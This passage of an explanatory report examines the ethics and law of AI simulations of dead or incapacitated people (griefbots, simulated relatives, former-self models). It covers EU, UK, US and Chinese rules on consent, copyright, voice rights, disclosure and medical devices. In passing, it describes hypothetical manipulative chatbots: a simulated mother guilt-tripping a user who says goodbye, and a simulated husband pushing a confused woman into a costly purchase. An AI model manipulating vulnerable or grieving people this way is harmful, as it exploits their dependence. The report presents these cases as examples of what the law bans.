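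Rob's objections deserve different answers. He is entitled to have his own messages left out, along with his father's replies about the divorce. As a parent, he can also decide that his sons will not use the model, and Beth should keep it switched off when they visit. His view of what Colin would have wanted is evidence, as Beth's is, and feeling more strongly does not give either of them the final word.

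They could look for better evidence by asking Colin's friends, or the person who helped him record, whether he talked about chatbots. If he had asked for a griefbot, Rob could still keep his messages out of it and refuse to use it, but his dislike of the idea would be a poor reason to stop Beth. If Colin had said that he wanted nobody putting words in his mouth, Beth should give up the plan, however much she misses him.

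Suppose they find only the story he recorded three times. This suggests he cared about getting facts right, so a system that invents his memories would suit him badly. That is a small clue, but his permission for the archive was also specific, so Beth should not clone his voice or have a model speak as him.

She can still ask the archive a question and hear her father's own recorded answer. If she wants a conversation, she could use a text chatbot that refers to Colin in the third person, draws only on the recordings and her own private messages from him, and links each claim to its source. It would not give her the feeling of talking to him that she wanted, and Rob may dislike even this. But it would not attribute invented words to their father or use anything of Rob's. She should choose a service that lets her delete the chatbot and does not advertise through it.

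Rob cannot practically enforce any of this if Beth builds the griefbot on a general assistant and says nothing. An agreement is more likely to last if she gets something she values from it and he does not demand that she stop talking to a machine about their father. They should also each keep a full copy of the 40 recordings, so that neither loses their father's real voice if the chatbot is later deleted.

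## What the law requires

Shi and DiFranzo searched 16 legal and policy documents for rules that might apply to AI models of the dead and found only rules that partly cover them. Lawyers mostly have to rely on laws about personal data, celebrity endorsements, private letters and decisions made for people who lack mental capacity. If Beth built a griefbot of her father at home, few courts would have a clear reason to stop her, and Rob would probably have more legal control over his own messages than over his father's voice.

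### May someone build a model of a dead person?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal information, does not apply to the dead, as Spitale and Germani note, citing its recital 27. The same recital allows member states to make their own rules. Denmark's data protection act continues to apply for ten years after a death. France lets people leave instructions about keeping, deleting or sharing their data. Italy lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights for family reasons, though people can forbid this in writing for online services. These rules could help a family get a father's recordings deleted, but they don't determine who may simulate him. British data protection law covers only living people.

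A dead man's messages also contain information about living people, which the GDPR does protect. Its exemption for purely personal or household activity would probably cover Beth if she pasted the family chat into a chatbot, but not the company that runs the chatbot. Rob could ask the company to erase what the chat reveals about his divorce, but the right to erasure has exceptions, and the company would first have to find the material.

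Families may struggle to get a dead relative's messages. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a dead 15-year-old had inherited access to her Facebook account, including her private messages. Most US states follow a model law under which an executor generally cannot read the contents of someone's emails unless that person had agreed. Neither rule covers whether heirs may use the messages to make a chatbot.

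Copyright gives heirs a different kind of control. The writer of a letter or message normally owns the copyright in it, if it is original enough, and in the EU, Britain and the United States this generally lasts for 70 years after the writer's death. A daughter who keeps her father's letters owns the paper but not the right to copy the words, which belongs to his estate. Rob owns the copyright in his own messages. Giving such material to a model may infringe copyright, depending on exceptions such as fair use in the United States. Copyright does not protect facts, a manner of writing or the sound of a voice, so a mourner who only describes her father to a chatbot, as the participants in the Boulder study described their relatives, is unlikely to infringe it.

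American rights in voice and likeness come mainly from state laws, most of them written with famous people in mind. California protects a dead person's name, voice and likeness for 70 years, mainly against unauthorised use in products and advertising, but only if these had commercial value when the person died or because of the death. AB 1836, in force since January 2025, added liability of at least $10,000 for putting an unauthorised digital replica of such a person in an audiovisual work or sound recording, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. New York's protection lasts 40 years and covers commercial uses of people whose identity had commercial value, as well as digital replicas of dead performers in certain productions. A retired joiner like Colin would normally fall outside both states' laws.

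Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives everyone a right over the use of their voice and likeness, which lasts at least ten years after death. It also allows lawsuits against companies that offer a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. The executor or heirs can give that authorisation for someone who has died. This provision could affect a griefbot company more than the maker of a general chatbot, which has many other purposes. It is not obvious from the Act what happens if heirs disagree.

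The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would give every American a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, but it gives families no rights unless it becomes law. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs who kept using it publicly could extend it to as long as 70 years.

China's courts have the most direct rule. If someone makes or uses a digital likeness of a dead person without authorisation and this harms the person's name, likeness or reputation, close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. The state broadcaster reports this rule on "AI resurrection" in 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026). It is part of the Supreme People's Court's guidance of 7 September 2026 on how judges should apply existing law to AI disputes. The court issued the guidance because China has no dedicated AI law, as its announcement, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*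 (2026), acknowledges.

This would suit the father of Qiao Renliang, the celebrity whom strangers simulated in public videos, but it is less useful within a family. Under Article 994, a spouse, children and parents can all bring a claim, so Rob could sue Beth. He would have to show that her griefbot had harmed Colin's name, likeness or reputation, which a private and affectionate one might not have done. The rule also leaves unclear whose authorisation Beth would need, since she is a close relative herself. Cheng (2025), in *The law of digital afterlife*, considers the technology and its commercial use most advanced in China, so Chinese courts may be among the first to face such a case.

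### May someone build a model of a living person who lacks capacity?

While the represented person is alive, data protection law applies in full. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using anyone's personal data and an additional justification for using health data, such as explicit consent. A former-self model can reveal health data even if every letter used to build it was written before the illness, because the product's purpose shows that the person is now impaired. A voice recording is also personal data, but it requires the additional justification only in some circumstances, such as when a company processes it to identify the speaker.

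The GDPR allows the use of health data when someone cannot consent and the use is necessary to protect their vital interests. This provision is meant for emergencies, not for relieving a husband's loneliness. The GDPR also normally requires a company to tell a person when it gets their data from somebody else. It does not say who can consent for an adult who lacks capacity, so that depends on national law.

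In China, the Supreme People's Court's guidance makes it an infringement to train on someone's voice without consent and generate a recognisable imitation. According to 央视新闻, the imitation need not be public, so a husband could infringe his wife's rights with a voice model that only he uses. The Beijing Internet Court had already ruled in April 2024, in the country's first case on AI voice infringement, that recreating an identifiable voice without consent can violate a person's rights, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026).

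A separate Chinese draft, published in April 2026, covers "digital virtual humans". According to the lawyer 黄 in *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, Article 7 would require anyone using sensitive personal information to model a person to get that person's separate consent. Consultation on the draft closed on 6 May (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, 2026).

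The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs decisions made on behalf of adults in England and Wales. Suppose Martin wants a former-self model of his wife Helen, who has dementia. He must start by assuming that she can decide for herself. She lacks capacity only if, even with help, her condition leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it up or communicate a choice. If she has capacity, nobody else can consent for her.

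If Helen lacks capacity, anyone deciding for her must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity, along with her values and the views of people who care for her. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the Supreme Court held that decision-makers should look at a person's welfare in the widest sense and try to see the matter from that person's point of view. So Martin's comfort could count if Helen would have cared about it.

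It is harder to say who has the authority to make this decision. Helen may have signed a lasting power of attorney, a document that lets someone she chose act for her. There are two kinds:

- One for health and welfare covers matters such as her medical treatment, where she lives and whom she sees. A model for Martin to use at home is not obviously part of her care.
- One for property and financial affairs covers her money and probably the copyright in her letters. English law has no general property right in a person's voice or face, so there may be nothing else for the attorney to license.

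The Act bars anyone from making certain decisions for another person, such as consenting to marriage, but creating a replica is not one of them. Someone could therefore ask the Court of Protection, which rules on disputes about people who lack capacity, to decide. But Martin might argue that the best-interests test doesn't apply because he is building the model for himself, not acting on Helen's behalf. No statute clearly settles whether he would be right. Helen could have reduced the uncertainty by writing her wishes about AI models into the power of attorney.

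American law has similar gaps, and the rules vary by state. Under the model law on digital accounts, an agent can generally read the contents of someone's emails only if the power of attorney expressly allows it, and that permission does not extend to imitating the writer. Tennessee's rule on voice tools lets parents authorise a replica of a child and heirs authorise one of a dead person, but it does not mention guardians of adults with dementia.

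The legal question about a simulated relative is usually whether carers may play it to someone who cannot consent to hearing it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act protects carers from liability for the care they give if they reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the care is in the person's best interests. They must also consider whether something less restrictive of the person's rights, such as music, would work as well. The Act doesn't mention deception. In a 2016 judgment on hidden medication, the Court of Protection called for a proper best-interests decision and regular reviews. Carers would be wise to make such a decision before hiding the fact that a voice is artificial, and to review it regularly.

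### What must the provider do?

Most of the new duties concern disclosure and dependence. The main ones have these dates:

| Rule | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Tell people they are dealing with AI; label deepfakes |
| New York law on AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 | Say that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours; respond to signs of suicidal thinking |
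| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Say that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled; have a suicide-prevention protocol; extra protection for children |
| China's measures on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | Disclose AI; act on dependence; allow easy exit; give notice of closure |
| China's digital virtual human measures | April 2026 draft | Display a "digital human" label throughout |

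The EU's duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI applies unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception might cover a mourner who made the griefbot herself, but it would not normally cover an AI phone call in a daughter's voice. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing products more time to add machine-readable marks to synthetic media, but did not propose delaying the duty to tell users.

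The AI Act also requires organisations that use deepfakes to disclose them, so a care home would have to say that a cloned voice is artificial. A daughter using a cloned voice privately would not, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. The Act's definition of a deepfake refers to content resembling "existing persons", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers people who have died.

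A notice may achieve little for a person with dementia who cannot understand or remember it. Under the preamble to the AI Act, providers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but the preamble gives no guidance for cases where no explanation works. California's test depends on what a reasonable person would believe, so a convincing clone is more likely to need a notice, but the person with dementia may still not understand it. If they did understand it, the notice might also remove the comfort that the imitation was meant to provide.

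Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. This could apply to a simulated husband that persuades a confused woman to buy something expensive. The ban does not list grief, so a mourner would have to show that one of those categories covers her or rely on the Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques.

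China's measures go furthest in regulating the user's relationship with the AI. They apply to services that imitate human personality and communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to a full translation by the Tokyo law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not aim to replace social contact or encourage addiction. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and add prominent reminders that the content is AI-generated if someone seems too dependent. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not try to keep them talking. A service could break that rule if its simulation of someone's mother answered "goodbye" by saying how lonely she would be.

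The measures let users copy or delete their chat records, and they require a provider that is closing to warn users in advance if it can. This would ease the secondary loss when a service closes, but the company does not have to hand over the model.

Article 13 of the December 2025 draft from 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China, would have barred providers from simulating older users' relatives or other people with a specific relationship to them. This would have outlawed most simulated relatives in dementia care. The final text dropped the ban, and its Article 15 instead requires providers to guide older users, display safety risks prominently and respond to requests for help. A company in China may therefore offer an older woman a simulated son, subject to the other rules, including consent to imitate him.

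Article 14 of the final text instead bans virtual relatives and virtual partners for anyone under 18, and a parent cannot waive the ban. It would be illegal to offer an eight-year-old a chatbot of his mother, even if she had made it for him before she died. The measures would probably not cover a service that only played her recordings, because it would not imitate her personality in conversation.

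The measures may be difficult to enforce. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $30,000, and that the measures probably do not apply to foreign providers. The measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. It is unclear whether they cover a general assistant such as Doubao once a user has set it up to imitate her grandmother.

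### When is it a medical device?

In the EU and the United States, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, and marketing is evidence of that intention. Software sold to treat or alleviate a disease can qualify, but software for general wellbeing usually does not.

A griefbot sold as "a way to remember Mum" is therefore unlikely to qualify as a medical device, but one sold to reduce the symptoms of prolonged grief disorder probably would, because that is a diagnosis. An app that lets a family share news in a daughter's voice may not be a device, but claiming that the voice reduces agitation in dementia would make it much more likely to count as one. A company whose advertisements promise treatment could not safely rely on a disclaimer to avoid the rules. If the product is a device, its maker must meet safety and performance requirements and may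 need outside approval, depending on the risk. China's measures also require human-like services that provide health care to follow the health authorities' rules.

A former-self model is harder to classify. Prolonged grief disorder requires a death, so a carer grieving for his living wife cannot be diagnosed with it for that grief. Software that comforts him might count as a medical device if its maker claimed that it treats his depression, but not simply because it eases ambiguous loss.

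Lindemann proposes regulating griefbots as medical devices. Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, so the law would have to change for the proposal to cover services that their makers do not sell for simulating the dead, such as Replika. Hatherley and colleagues call these services "covert".

Therapists face separate rules. Since August 2025, Illinois has prohibited licensed professionals from letting AI communicate directly with clients as part of therapy. A grief therapist there could not lawfully add a talking avatar to the empty-chair exercise, even if the patient consented and she supervised it closely.

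### The three uses compared

| Question | Griefbot | Simulated relative | Former-self model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May someone make it? | Usually, for private use. Publishing or selling it may require permission from heirs. Gap: few rules protect ordinary people who have died. | Yes, if a living relative agrees to the imitation. For a dead relative, the griefbot rules apply. | Yes, with the represented person's valid consent. Gap: private use by a spouse after capacity is lost. |
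| Who decides if someone cannot? | Heirs hold some rights. Gap: heirs who disagree. | In England and Wales, carers can decide in the listener's best interests. Gap: no specific rule on deceptive imitation. | Gap: authority over care or money does not clearly extend to a replica. |
| Must the provider disclose that it is AI? | Generally, in the EU, China, New York and California, with exceptions. Gap: griefbots made on general assistants. | The same rules apply. Gap: listeners who cannot understand the notice. | The same rules apply. Gap: chatbot notices inform the user, not the person whom the model imitates. |
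| Is it a medical device? | Probably, if sold to treat prolonged grief disorder. | Probably, if sold to reduce dementia symptoms. | Possibly, if sold to treat a carer's diagnosed illness. Gap: ambiguous loss is not a diagnosis. |
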